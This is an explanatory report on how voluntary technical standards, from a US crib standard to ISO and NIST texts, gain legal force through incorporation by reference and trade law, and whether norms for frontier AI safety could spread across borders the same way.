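# How AI Safety Standards Spread Across Borders Through Incorporation by Reference

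## What are technical standards, and what does it mean for a law to refer to one?

A technical standard is a published document of requirements, methods or guidance that is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. Standards specify, for example, the dimensions of a shipping container or how a laboratory measures lead in paint. Lawmakers and regulators often give a standard legal effect by naming it in a law or regulation instead of reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Any country can name the same standard, so one that a committee drafted in Geneva or Pennsylvania can bind manufacturers on another continent.

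Since 2023, AI companies, governments and standards bodies have written norms for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These norms cover, for example, how a developer tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and what the developer does if it could. Most of them began as promises or guidance. Standards in cybersecurity, product safety and accounting have spread across borders through laws that refer to them, and the norms for frontier AI may do the same. Whether they do depends largely on how closely they resemble those older standards.

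### What counts as a standard

Definitions of "standard" differ, and the differences have legal consequences. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, according to the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. Such a standard may be mandatory or voluntary. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds all its members, uses "standard" only for documents with which compliance is not mandatory and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations". The agreement also covers documents that are not based on consensus.

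EU law also limits which organisations can issue a standard. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), an international standard comes from ISO, the IEC or the International Telecommunication Union, a European standard from an organisation listed in the regulation's annex, and a national standard from a body that a member state has notified to the European Commission. The American standard for baby cribs fits the WTO's definition, but it is not a standard in EU law because the private organisation that wrote it, ASTM International, is not one of these bodies.

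### Who writes them

ISO was founded in 1947, and its members are national standards bodies. It had 172 members in 2024, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*. The IEC, which is four decades older, develops standards for electrical technology. The World Bank (2025) counted 132 ISO standards in 1960, 11,461 in 2000 and 20,953 in its latest tally. ISO says its own store has more than 25,703.

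In Europe, CEN writes standards for most industries, CENELEC for electrical goods and ETSI for telecommunications. The European Commission can ask them for a standard to support an EU law, known as a harmonised standard, and national bodies must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The United States has no such hierarchy. Private organisations write most American standards, and one of them, ASTM, which dates from 1898, has about 13,000 by the World Bank's count. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, also publishes measurement methods and guidance free of charge. Its staff consult widely, but it has no outside members who vote on the text.

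In standard-setting, consensus means the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. At ISO, a proposal goes ahead if a simple majority of a committee's participating members approve it and at least five of them nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, and its members act as independent experts rather than on instructions from their countries. The draft goes to the committee for comment, then to every ISO member for a three-month vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The final text must meet the same thresholds in a second vote. The process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

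### What standards contain

A product standard specifies what a product must be like. ASTM F1169, the crib standard, covers structural strength, dimensions and warning labels. A test method describes how to measure a property, and somebody else decides what result is acceptable. ISO 6892-1, for example, describes how to stretch a metal specimen until it breaks. A management-system standard governs an organisation's procedures. ISO 9001, on quality management, requires a certified firm to set objectives, keep records, audit itself and correct faults, but does not specify how good its products must be. A code of practice, such as the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 on information security, recommends measures, typically using "should" where a requirement would use "shall".

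Checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard is a separate activity called conformity assessment, which includes testing, inspection and certification. A manufacturer can check its own goods, or an outside laboratory or auditor can do it. The standard determines what the check can show. A laboratory can report that a crib slat held under a given load, but an auditor working from ISO 9001 can report only that a firm follows its procedures.

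### An example: baby cribs in the United States

In 2008 Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to make voluntary standards for infant products mandatory, either substantially unchanged or in a stricter form. The CPSC issued a crib rule in 2010 that named ASTM F1169-10, with modifications. The current version, in the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026), requires every full-size crib to comply with "all applicable provisions of ASTM F1169-25", the edition ASTM approved on 15 December 2025.

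That sentence contains no measurements, so a manufacturer has to look them up in ASTM's document. For example, a crib with mesh sides needs a rigid barrier rising at least 5 inches above the mattress support, and no gap wider than 1 inch may open between mesh and barrier when a tester pushes the mesh outward with 20 pounds of force. US agencies must publish their rules, and NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference* (2016) explains that incorporation by reference lets them meet that duty by referring to material already published elsewhere. The figures in ASTM's document have the same legal force as if the CPSC had printed them in the regulation. They bind importers as well as domestic manufacturers, so a factory abroad that wants American customers must meet them. Conformity assessment is also compulsory. A laboratory that the CPSC has accepted must test samples, and the manufacturer or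 importer must issue a certificate.

The "25" in the standard's name makes this a dated reference, which points to a single fixed edition. Under *Full Size Baby Cribs*, a Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) guide for businesses, a crib from 2015 has to meet the 2013 edition and one from 2020 has to meet the 2019 edition. Normally a dated reference changes only when the regulator amends the rule, but Congress provided a shortcut for infant products. Once ASTM notifies the CPSC of a revision, the agency has 90 days to reject it on the ground that it does not improve safety. Otherwise the new edition becomes law 180 days after the notice.

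ASTM gave notice of the 2025 edition on 2 February 2026. The CPSC invited comments and received eight, seven of them from students completing a class assignment. It had little need for more, because the statute would bring the new edition into force whether or not the agency acted. That was due to happen on 1 August, and the *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* in the Code of Federal Regulations now refers to the 2025 edition.

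Even this American rule draws partly on foreign standards. According to ASTM International's *ASTM Crib Safety Standards Approved for Inclusion in U.S. CPSC Ruling*, when ASTM revised its crib standards in 2010, CPSC chairman Inez Tenenbaum said they included elements of Health Canada's standard and the European standard EN 716.

### Why legislators refer to standards

A regulator that needs a technical rule can write one or adopt an existing standard. Emily Bremer, who studied this choice for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, made the case for adoption in ASTM International's *Standards, Regulations and Incorporation by Reference*. Writing a standard takes an agency money and time, and the agency cannot easily assemble the engineers who sit on standards committees. An existing standard is ready to use, and industry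 usually follows it already, so fewer firms violate the new rule and enforcement is cheaper. ASTM earns part of its income by selling standards, but Congress had reached the same view long before Bremer made this case. Since 1995, federal law has directed agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to ones they write themselves.

Borrowing a finished standard is quick, but adopting each new edition ordinarily requires a new rulemaking, and Bremer found that some agencies lacked the time and resources to keep up. An undated reference, which follows the standard through every revision, would avoid this problem. Bremer opposed undated references in US regulations because they would deprive agencies of control over their own rules and might unlawfully transfer regulatory power to private organisations. The crib statute is a compromise, under which ASTM's revisions take effect automatically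 unless the CPSC vetoes them. Another drawback of borrowing is that people may have to pay a private publisher to read the law in full.

The remaining reason is trade. A country can bar an import that fails a technical regulation, whereas a product that departs from a voluntary standard only risks losing customers. Each country that writes its own technical rules therefore raises foreign producers' costs, and a shared standard lowers them. WTO members have also agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. For AI, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe several countries incorporating the same standards into their regulations as one form of "regulatory interoperability". They want more of it because firms operating across borders are already unsure which of the many frameworks and standards to follow.

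### The norms for frontier AI

A legislator looking for something to borrow on frontier AI would find six main candidates.

Frontier safety frameworks are the developers' own policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests the company runs to detect them, and the safeguards it will apply if they appear.

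Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on orders from Congress. The framework applies to all kinds of AI and divides risk management into four functions: "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which a system operates and the harms it could cause, "measure" covers tests and metrics, and "manage" covers the response. In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative AI that suggests actions to address twelve risks. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

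ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee developed it. The subcommittee has published 34 AI standards and has 41 more in development, according to Digital Watch's *International Organization for Standardization*. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must set an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists controls to choose from, for areas such as data quality and incident reporting. Outside auditors can certify the organisation, but the standard contains no test for dangerous capabilities.

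The General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary EU code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Several laws define which models they cover by a threshold of training compute, which is a number rather than a document. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These laws use a figure such as 10^25 operations because training compute roughly tracks capability and a developer can estimate it in advance.

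### Why few of these are standards in the strict sense

Of these texts, only ISO/IEC 42001 meets the full ISO and IEC definition, because a recognised body approved it by consensus. The NIST framework comes closest among the rest. A government agency wrote it for general use, and the WTO's definition allows government authors, but no membership voted on it and NIST is not on the EU's list. The WTO agreement covers only products and the ways of making them, so it is doubtful that it covers texts on how to run an organisation, including ISO/IEC 42001. The GPAI Code is called a code of practice, but no standards body approved it. The Seoul commitments are a pledge by named companies, and a safety framework is one company's policy for itself. The shortage of standards is particular to frontier AI, since Faveri and Shank's report points to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards.

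The CPSC could name ASTM F1169-25 because ASTM keeps that edition fixed and every crib maker works from the same text. Frontier safety frameworks have no common text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's differ in their thresholds and vocabulary, and either company can revise its own at any time. A legislator can require each developer to write a framework and follow it, but the substance of the duty then varies from one company to the next. The privileges that trade law and EU law give to standards from recognised bodies also don't apply to these frameworks, unless a standards body takes up the content and issues it under its own procedure.

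The other difficulty is what AI standards contain. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, lists what an effective AI standard should have: performance requirements, disclosure of data, transparent methods of validation, protection against attacks, and a stated level of acceptable risk. The crib standard covers the equivalent items that matter for a crib, down to the force and the width of the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out procedures that an auditor can check, but it does not specify how safe a frontier model must be. Safety frameworks come closer to doing so, but each developer sets the limit for itself.

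## How does a voluntary standard acquire legal force, step by step?

The American crib rule makes compliance with a standard mandatory. Legislators also refer to standards in weaker ways, some of which let a firm ignore the standard as long as it discloses that. Six forms of reference cover most of the range.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a standards body publishes Standard T, on testing AI models before release. The 2026 edition requires outside experts to spend at least 200 hours trying to extract dangerous help from a model, for instance with a cyberattack. In 2028 the body publishes a new edition that raises the minimum to 400 hours. A legislature could refer to T in any of these ways, from weakest to strongest:

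| Form of reference | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Each developer must state publicly whether it follows Standard T. |
| Duty to consider | Each developer must take Standard T into account when planning its tests. |
| Safe harbour | A developer that followed Standard T is not liable for inadequate testing. |
| Presumption of conformity | Each developer must test adequately. Regulators must presume that a developer following Standard T has done so. |
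| Mandatory dated reference | Each developer must test as the 2026 edition of Standard T requires. |
| Mandatory undated reference | Each developer must test as Standard T requires, as amended from time to time. |

Under a duty to disclose, a developer can legally spend only 50 hours on testing if it says so. It breaks the law if it says nothing or falsely claims to follow T. Any pressure to test more comes from customers and journalists who read the disclosure. After the 2028 revision, a developer that still stops at 200 hours must disclose that it follows an old edition, but it need not test for longer.

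Under a duty to consider, the developer must also have reasons for its choice. It may still settle on 50 hours, but a regulator can ask for evidence that it considered T and had grounds for rejecting it. A developer that never considered T is in breach even if its own tests were better. When the 2028 edition appears, the developer must consider it too, unless the law names the 2026 edition. WTO members have a similar duty to one another. They must give positive consideration to accepting each other's technical regulations as equivalent, but may refuse if they doubt that the foreign rule achieves the same objectives.

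A safe harbour gives firms that follow the standard a legal defence, which may be complete or partial. Suppose someone uses the model in a cyberattack and the victims sue. A developer that did the 200 hours can use the defence. One that did 50 has not broken the law for that reason alone, but it must persuade the court that 50 hours was careful enough. T will probably come up anyway, because courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care even when no statute mentions it. If the safe harbour names the 2026 edition, a developer that stops at 200 hours stays protected even after the 2028 revision raises the minimum to 400. If it names no edition, the developer must move to 400 hours to keep its protection.

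Under a presumption of conformity, the law requires testing but does not require developers to use T. If a developer has done T's 200 hours, a regulator who thinks the testing inadequate has to prove it. A developer that uses its own method has to prove that its testing is adequate. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) stresses that the EU's version shifts the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply. In practice, the presumption can push firms strongly towards the standard, because any firm that departs from it has to defend an unfamiliar method in detail. The 2028 edition brings no presumption until the authorities recognise it, and they can also withdraw recognition from the 2026 edition.

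When a law makes a specific edition of a standard mandatory, companies must follow the method in that edition. A company that tests for fewer hours than the standard requires breaks the law. So does one that uses a different method, even if that method finds more dangers, unless the regulator has the power to accept equivalents. A newer edition has no legal effect until someone amends the law, which can take decades. Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (2013) found US workplace-safety rules that still referred to crane standards from the 1960s.

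Under a mandatory undated reference, a developer that tests for 200 hours starts breaking the law when the 2028 edition takes effect. The law changes without any action by legislators or officials, some of whom may not know that it has changed.

### How a US agency makes a standard binding

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US agencies to prefer consensus standards, except where using them would be unlawful or impractical. President Clinton signed it on 7 March 1996, according to the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. The act put into statute a 1980s policy that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, had set out in Circular A-119.

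To count as a voluntary consensus body under the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), an organisation must let interested parties take part, prevent any single interest from dominating, give notice of its work, hear appeals and reach general agreement. The organisation need not be American, and agencies consider, among other factors, whether a standard is international. An agency that writes its own standard instead of using an existing consensus standard must report its reasons through NIST.

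Federal agencies seldom have to explain why they used a government-written standard instead of a private one. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) lists 83 such substitutes still in use in fiscal year 2024, excluding those of the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently. One of the two new ones came from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, after Congress ordered warning labels for packs of button batteries, which can injure children who swallow them. The commission's staff compared 14 documents, three of them Australian, and found that none met the statute's labelling requirements. The commission therefore wrote its own labelling rule for the packs, but it incorporated a private standard, UL 4200A, for products that contain the batteries.

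Where no suitable consensus standard exists, as with most frontier AI norms, the circular lets an agency use a suitable standard from another source, write its own, or ask a standards body to develop one.

Suppose a US agency with authority over AI models wanted to make Standard T binding. It would first publish a proposed rule for public comment. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the introduction to the proposal to summarise T and explain how interested people can obtain it. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, the agency must request approval from the Director of the Federal Register, whose office publishes the government's daily journal of rules. The agency must also deposit a copy of T with that office.

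Referring to T satisfies the agency's duty to publish its rules only if T is "reasonably available" to the people affected and the Director approves the reference. The final rule must give T's title, date, edition, publisher and identification number, and make clear that T is a requirement. The Director does not judge whether 200 hours of testing is enough. When it revised the procedure, the Office of the Federal Register (2014) described itself as a procedural agency without the expertise for such questions. It also declined to require free online copies, arguing that doing so would exceed its powers and might force agencies to go back to writing their own standards. Campaigners and publishers have since fought over this position in court.

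Part 51 limits approval to one edition and excludes later amendments. To move from the 2026 edition to the 2028 one, the agency must publish a notice, amend the Code of Federal Regulations and file the new text. Under the circular, agencies should review each reference every three to five years. For an uncontroversial update, they can issue a direct final rule, which skips the proposal stage. An agency that decides against the newest edition should explain why.

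An agency could avoid this work by writing a rule that requires adequate testing in general terms and naming T only in a guidance document, as one way to comply. Guidance needs no formal comment period, so the agency could replace the 2026 edition quickly. Bremer advised against this approach. The agency may struggle to punish a firm that ignores the guidance unless the firm has also broken the underlying rule. The practice is also controversial because agencies can use it to settle the substance of a rule without the usual public procedure.

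Federal agencies use incorporation by reference heavily. In 2026 NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* listed 20,562 references in federal regulations, to 8,719 different standards. *A Multidimensional Problem* (Bremer, 2015) reported 12,486 references in the same database in May 2015. References outnumber standards because agencies often name one document in several rules, sometimes in different editions. A single 2026 rulemaking on financial data, for example, put one standard for identifying financial instruments into at least eight parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. The total is a rough guide to the influence of private standards because it includes the government's own manuals, such as the Postal Service's mailing rules, and omits some large categories, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's orders to fix unsafe aircraft. Bremer put the share of private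 standards that had entered federal regulations at about 2 to 4 per cent.

### How the EU orders a standard and gives it effect

A US agency usually picks an existing standard, while the European Commission more often has one written to fit a law. EU product laws typically set "essential requirements" for what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Bisconti and Galisai describe the process from the law to the finished standard.

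The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a request listing the legal provisions that need support, the target dates and the kind of document it expects. If CEN and CENELEC accept, a technical committee drafts the text with delegates from national standards bodies. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, whose projects include EN 18286, on quality management. An annex to the draft, known as Annex Z, matches the standard's requirements to the provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. The national standards bodies then comment on the draft in an enquiry and decide on the final text in a formal vote.

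After a successful vote, the standard gains legal effect only once the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a firm that follows the standard has the presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements that Annex Z covers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. If the standards bodies don't deliver an adequate standard, some EU laws allow the Commission to adopt its own common specifications.

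Like US agencies, the EU uses dated references. Each citation covers a particular edition, so a revised standard needs a new assessment and citation. Because the citation is in the Official Journal rather than the law itself, the Commission can update it without reopening the law. The standard also stays voluntary. If the EU had a harmonised Standard T, a developer could still use its own method but would have to prove that it was adequate.

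Under the Vienna Agreement, the European standards bodies can work on a draft in parallel with ISO, so an international committee can write much of a standard that later carries the presumption of conformity.

### The objection to undated references

The main objection to undated references is constitutional. Legislators who adopt the 2026 edition of T can read it first, but if they adopt T "as amended", they also adopt changes that nobody has written yet, and whoever writes those changes makes law. If T's publisher later raises the minimum to 400 hours, developers face penalties under a rule that no elected person or public official chose.

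Bremer objected that an undated reference transfers power to private organisations, which a dated reference does not do. Bremer also pointed out that under an undated reference the public loses its chance to comment on each new edition.

The objection is stronger when the standard is written outside the United States. If a US rule required developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001 as amended, a committee in which other countries can outvote the United States could change American law. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) examines an existing case, the Lacey Act, a US statute that makes it an offence to trade in wildlife or plants taken in violation of foreign law. Because the Act covers foreign law as it changes, a foreign government can alter what counts as a crime in the United States. Larkin contrasts this with the constitutional rule that a federal law must pass both houses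 of Congress and go to the president.

Recent American cases indicate how much help courts will let agencies take from private bodies. According to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme by six votes to three in June 2025. A private company helps to run the scheme, but the Federal Communications Commission made every decision itself and the company's advice was not binding.

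A harder case arose when Congress authorized a private corporation to write and enforce national safety rules for horse racing. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law because the corporation's rulemaking was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission. Congress then gave the commission power to cancel, add to or change the rules. In June 2026 the court accepted that arrangement for rulemaking but again rejected the corporation's enforcement powers (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that appeals courts disagree about the enforcement powers.

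On this reasoning, a private body may draft binding rules if a public body can override them. The crib statute probably meets this test, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission can veto a new ASTM edition. An undated reference to Standard T with no such veto would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

Defenders of undated references argue that the legislature keeps ultimate control because it can repeal the reference if it dislikes a new edition. They also argue that the legislature has already made the important choice, that developers must test, and has left only the details to the standards body. Some scholars add that the US Constitution contains no general ban on delegating to private bodies, so a court should ask the same questions as it would about a delegation to an agency. Federal drug law offers a precedent, since it defines an adulterated drug partly by standards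 that the United States Pharmacopeia, a private organisation, publishes and revises, and breaking that law is a crime. Critics answer that Congress gave the organisation no principle to guide its revisions.

In *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency* (2023), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld an undated reference to another government's rules. Minnesota had adopted California's vehicle emission standards "as amended", and the court rejected car dealers' argument that this handed the state's rulemaking to California. The case was easy in some respects, since federal law lets a state depart from national vehicle standards only by matching California's.

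The argument that standards bodies only supply details is much stronger for some standards than for others. The number of hours experts spend on a test is arguably a detail. But the test result that should block a model's release depends on how much risk the public ought to bear, so a committee that revises that threshold is making policy. Similarly, Office of Management and Budget guidance allows agencies to give test methods and units of measurement less scrutiny than standards with less objective content, and agencies keep the power to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

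### The United States and Canada compared

Canada is far more permissive about undated references. Since 2015, its Statutory Instruments Act has allowed federal regulators to incorporate a document as it stands on a given date or as amended from time to time ("ambulatory incorporation" in Canadian legal usage). A Canadian regulator with the necessary powers could name Standard T without an edition, and the 400-hour minimum would then bind developers without any new regulation.

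The main exception concerns texts that the government writes itself. An MP told the House of Commons justice committee, according to openparliament.ca, that ambulatory incorporation is not available for material solely within a department's control. Otherwise officials could change a binding rule by editing their own manual, bypassing the procedure for making regulations. In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register similarly presumes that an agency should not incorporate its own publications, partly because the federal code might become just an index of documents kept elsewhere. For documents from outside government, Canadian regulators may accept future editions in advance, but American agencies may not.

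Canadian courts accepted the underlying idea long before 2015. In 1968 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal law that applied provincial trucking rules, including any future changes, to carriers operating across provincial borders. The court reasoned that Parliament had adopted the provinces' rules as its own without delegating any power to them. A US agency could not use that reasoning to adopt future changes to a standard, because part 51 limits it to the approved edition. It would need a special statute from Congress, like the one for cribs.

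## Why does one country adopt a standard written in another?

A country's reasons for adopting a foreign standard affect how likely it is to enforce it. A government that copies a standard to keep an export market open has less reason to enforce it at home than one that has seen the standard work. Five reasons account for most adoptions, and several often apply at once. The best clue to which one matters most is what the country copied, when it did so and what it left out.

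### Five reasons for borrowing

Market access is the most familiar reason. If a foreign crib maker with American customers finds that a separate line for its home market costs more than it saves, it will build every crib to the ASTM standard. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the European version as the Brussels effect. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out Bradford's five conditions for it. The EU market must be big enough that firms want to be in it. The EU must be able to write and enforce rules, and the rules must be strict enough that meeting them usually satisfies other countries too. Regulation must not drive customers away. It must also be hard to make one version of the product for Europe and another for everyone else.

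The Brussels effect is de facto when firms choose to follow an EU rule worldwide, even in countries where no law requires it. It becomes de jure when other governments write the rule into their own law, often because exporters who already comply lobby for it. The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) notes that Apple and Google applied the GDPR to their global business. The law also inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

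Commentators use the term loosely, but Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes these effects from extraterritorial application. The AI Act binds a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU. In that case the EU is applying its own law, without any other country adopting it.

Countries also adopt foreign standards for their network benefits, which grow as more countries use the same standard. Almost any size of shipping container would do, provided that ports everywhere use the same one. Data protection can work in a similar way. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to a foreign country unless the European Commission has found that country's protection adequate. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes EU-style digital rules, cites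 a study of these decisions. The study found that digital trade rose by up to 14 per cent in countries that obtained one, and that they traded more with one another as well as with the EU. Where network benefits drive adoption, countries join faster as membership grows, and they tend to leave the text alone because changes would reduce compatibility.

A trade partner or lender can also make adoption a condition of a deal. Japan already had a data protection law when it sought an EU adequacy decision, but it had to adopt Supplementary Rules to get one. These give extra protection to personal data received from the EU, so a company in Japan may have to treat a European customer's records more carefully than a Japanese customer's. Because the extra protection covers only data from the EU, it is good evidence that Japan adopted the rules under pressure. Lenders have similarly used loan conditions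 to promote international accounting standards.

Governments with few specialists often copy a well-known foreign text because it saves them work and lends them credibility. Kenya's 2019 data protection law borrowed heavily from the GDPR, although the African Union had a data protection convention of its own. The EU supported the Kenyan bill, so imitation was probably not the only reason for the borrowing. Countries that imitate often end up with laws their institutions cannot carry out. Kenya's regulator reported that it lacked 76 per cent of the resources it needed for its 2022 to 2025 plan. Cape Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines.

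Learning from results means waiting to see what a rule did elsewhere and taking only what worked. Clear cases are hard to find. Before India drafted a digital competition bill in 2024, a committee compared the laws of several jurisdictions, including the EU's Digital Markets Act. The EU act's main duties for large platforms began only in March of that year, so the committee could compare texts but hardly any results. Crum expects learning to matter more for AI, because regulators everywhere are unsure what works. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call such a setting experimentalist governance, in which each jurisdiction tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively. One sign of it is borrowing in both directions, as when the EU took the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

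### The duty to start from international standards

For products, trade law can also require a government to use an international standard, whether or not it likes the text. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis for" the regulation if that standard exists or is nearly complete. It may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or preventing deception. Governments also have an incentive to follow international standards because, under Article 2.5, a regulation that accords with them is presumed, subject to rebuttal, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

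*International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) points out that the duty leaves governments some freedom over which standard to use and how. That freedom has caused friction in WTO committees and negotiations, and in disputes, the most important of which was about tinned fish.

A 1989 European regulation allowed firms to sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. It lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body under two UN agencies, had adopted a voluntary standard covering 21 species, including both of these. The standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species and let sellers call the others "sardines" with a country, a region, the species or its common name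 in front. A Peruvian canner could therefore sell "Peruvian sardines" under the Codex standard, but could not use the word "sardines" at all under the European regulation.

Peru requested consultations in March 2001, and a WTO panel ruled in its favour in May 2002. The European Communities, as the EU's trade arm was then known, appealed, but the WTO Appellate Body rejected most of its arguments in *European Communities* (2002), usually called *EC–Sardines*.

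The Europeans argued that their regulation was older than the WTO agreement, which took effect in 1995. The Appellate Body ruled that Article 2.4 of the agreement covers any regulation still in force. The panel had pointed out that governments could otherwise avoid an international standard by legislating before it appeared.

They also argued that Codex had not adopted its standard by consensus. The Appellate Body replied that the drafters of the WTO agreement had deliberately left a consensus requirement out of their definition of a standard.

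The main argument was over the words "as a basis for". The European regulation, like the Codex standard, reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, and the Europeans thought a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The Appellate Body required a very strong and very close relationship. At a minimum, a regulation based on a standard cannot contradict it, and a government may not ignore any of the standard's relevant parts. The Europeans had ignored the part that allowed other fish to be called "X sardines". They replied that this part was irrelevant because their regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

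The Europeans did win on the burden of proof. The panel had required them to show that the Codex standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body held that Peru had to show that the standard was effective and appropriate. Peru did so, according to a summary by InforMEA (2002), a UN database on environmental agreements. The European case for a stricter rule depended on consumers understanding "sardines" to mean only the European species, and the panel had not found this to be true in most member states.

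According to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, the two sides extended the compliance deadline to 1 July 2003 and notified the WTO of a settlement that month. The Europeans amended their regulation so that canners could sell other species as sardines if the label also gave the scientific name. The Codex standard was voluntary, and no European legislator had referred to it, but it still limited what European law could require on a label.

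Such a ruling would be harder to enforce today. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a government that loses before a panel can often stall the case by appealing.

### Would norms for frontier AI count?

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards are international. In 2000 the WTO committee on technical barriers adopted six principles for developing international standards: openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM, concludes that the process used to develop a standard makes it international, whichever body wrote it. This reading benefits ASTM because it lets a private American organisation claim the same status as ISO. EU law does not accept it and recognises only three named bodies.

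The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2012) concerned American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members. Countries could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, so it did not qualify.

Most norms for frontier AI would fail this test. Outsiders have no vote on a company's safety framework. The GPAI Code of Practice comes from one region, as do the European standards from CEN and CENELEC, which are not open to every country. NIST's framework comes from one country's government. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from bodies open to every country, but the agreement may not cover it because it is not a product standard. A country that disregarded all of these texts would therefore probably not breach Article 2.4.

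WTO members generally must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. This duty would extend to testing AI models for dangerous capabilities if ISO and the IEC published a method for it and WTO members accepted that a model is a product. A company's testing practice could then gain force in trade law if a standards committee adopted it. Because the duty covers regulations already in force, it would also apply to AI laws passed before the standard existed. A government that wanted stricter limits could still argue that the standard was too weak to achieve its objective.

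### Does borrowed law work?

Legal scholars call a rule that moves between countries a legal transplant, and they have long disagreed about whether such rules survive the move. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is the main way legal systems change. He thought rules move easily, even between very different societies, and that borrowers need to know little about how a rule worked in its original country. His best evidence was Roman law, which much of Europe adopted centuries after the society that produced it had disappeared.

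Pierre Legrand argued in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) that a rule consists of words together with the meaning that a particular legal culture gives them. Because that meaning cannot cross a border, a country that adopts another's words ends up with a different rule.

They disagree mostly about what a rule is, so evidence alone cannot settle the question. Each is right about some technical standards. Pushing on the mesh of a crib with 20 pounds of force is the same in Nairobi and Ohio. But a duty to keep a model's risk "acceptable" depends on what local regulators, engineers and judges consider acceptable, so Legrand's objection applies almost fully.

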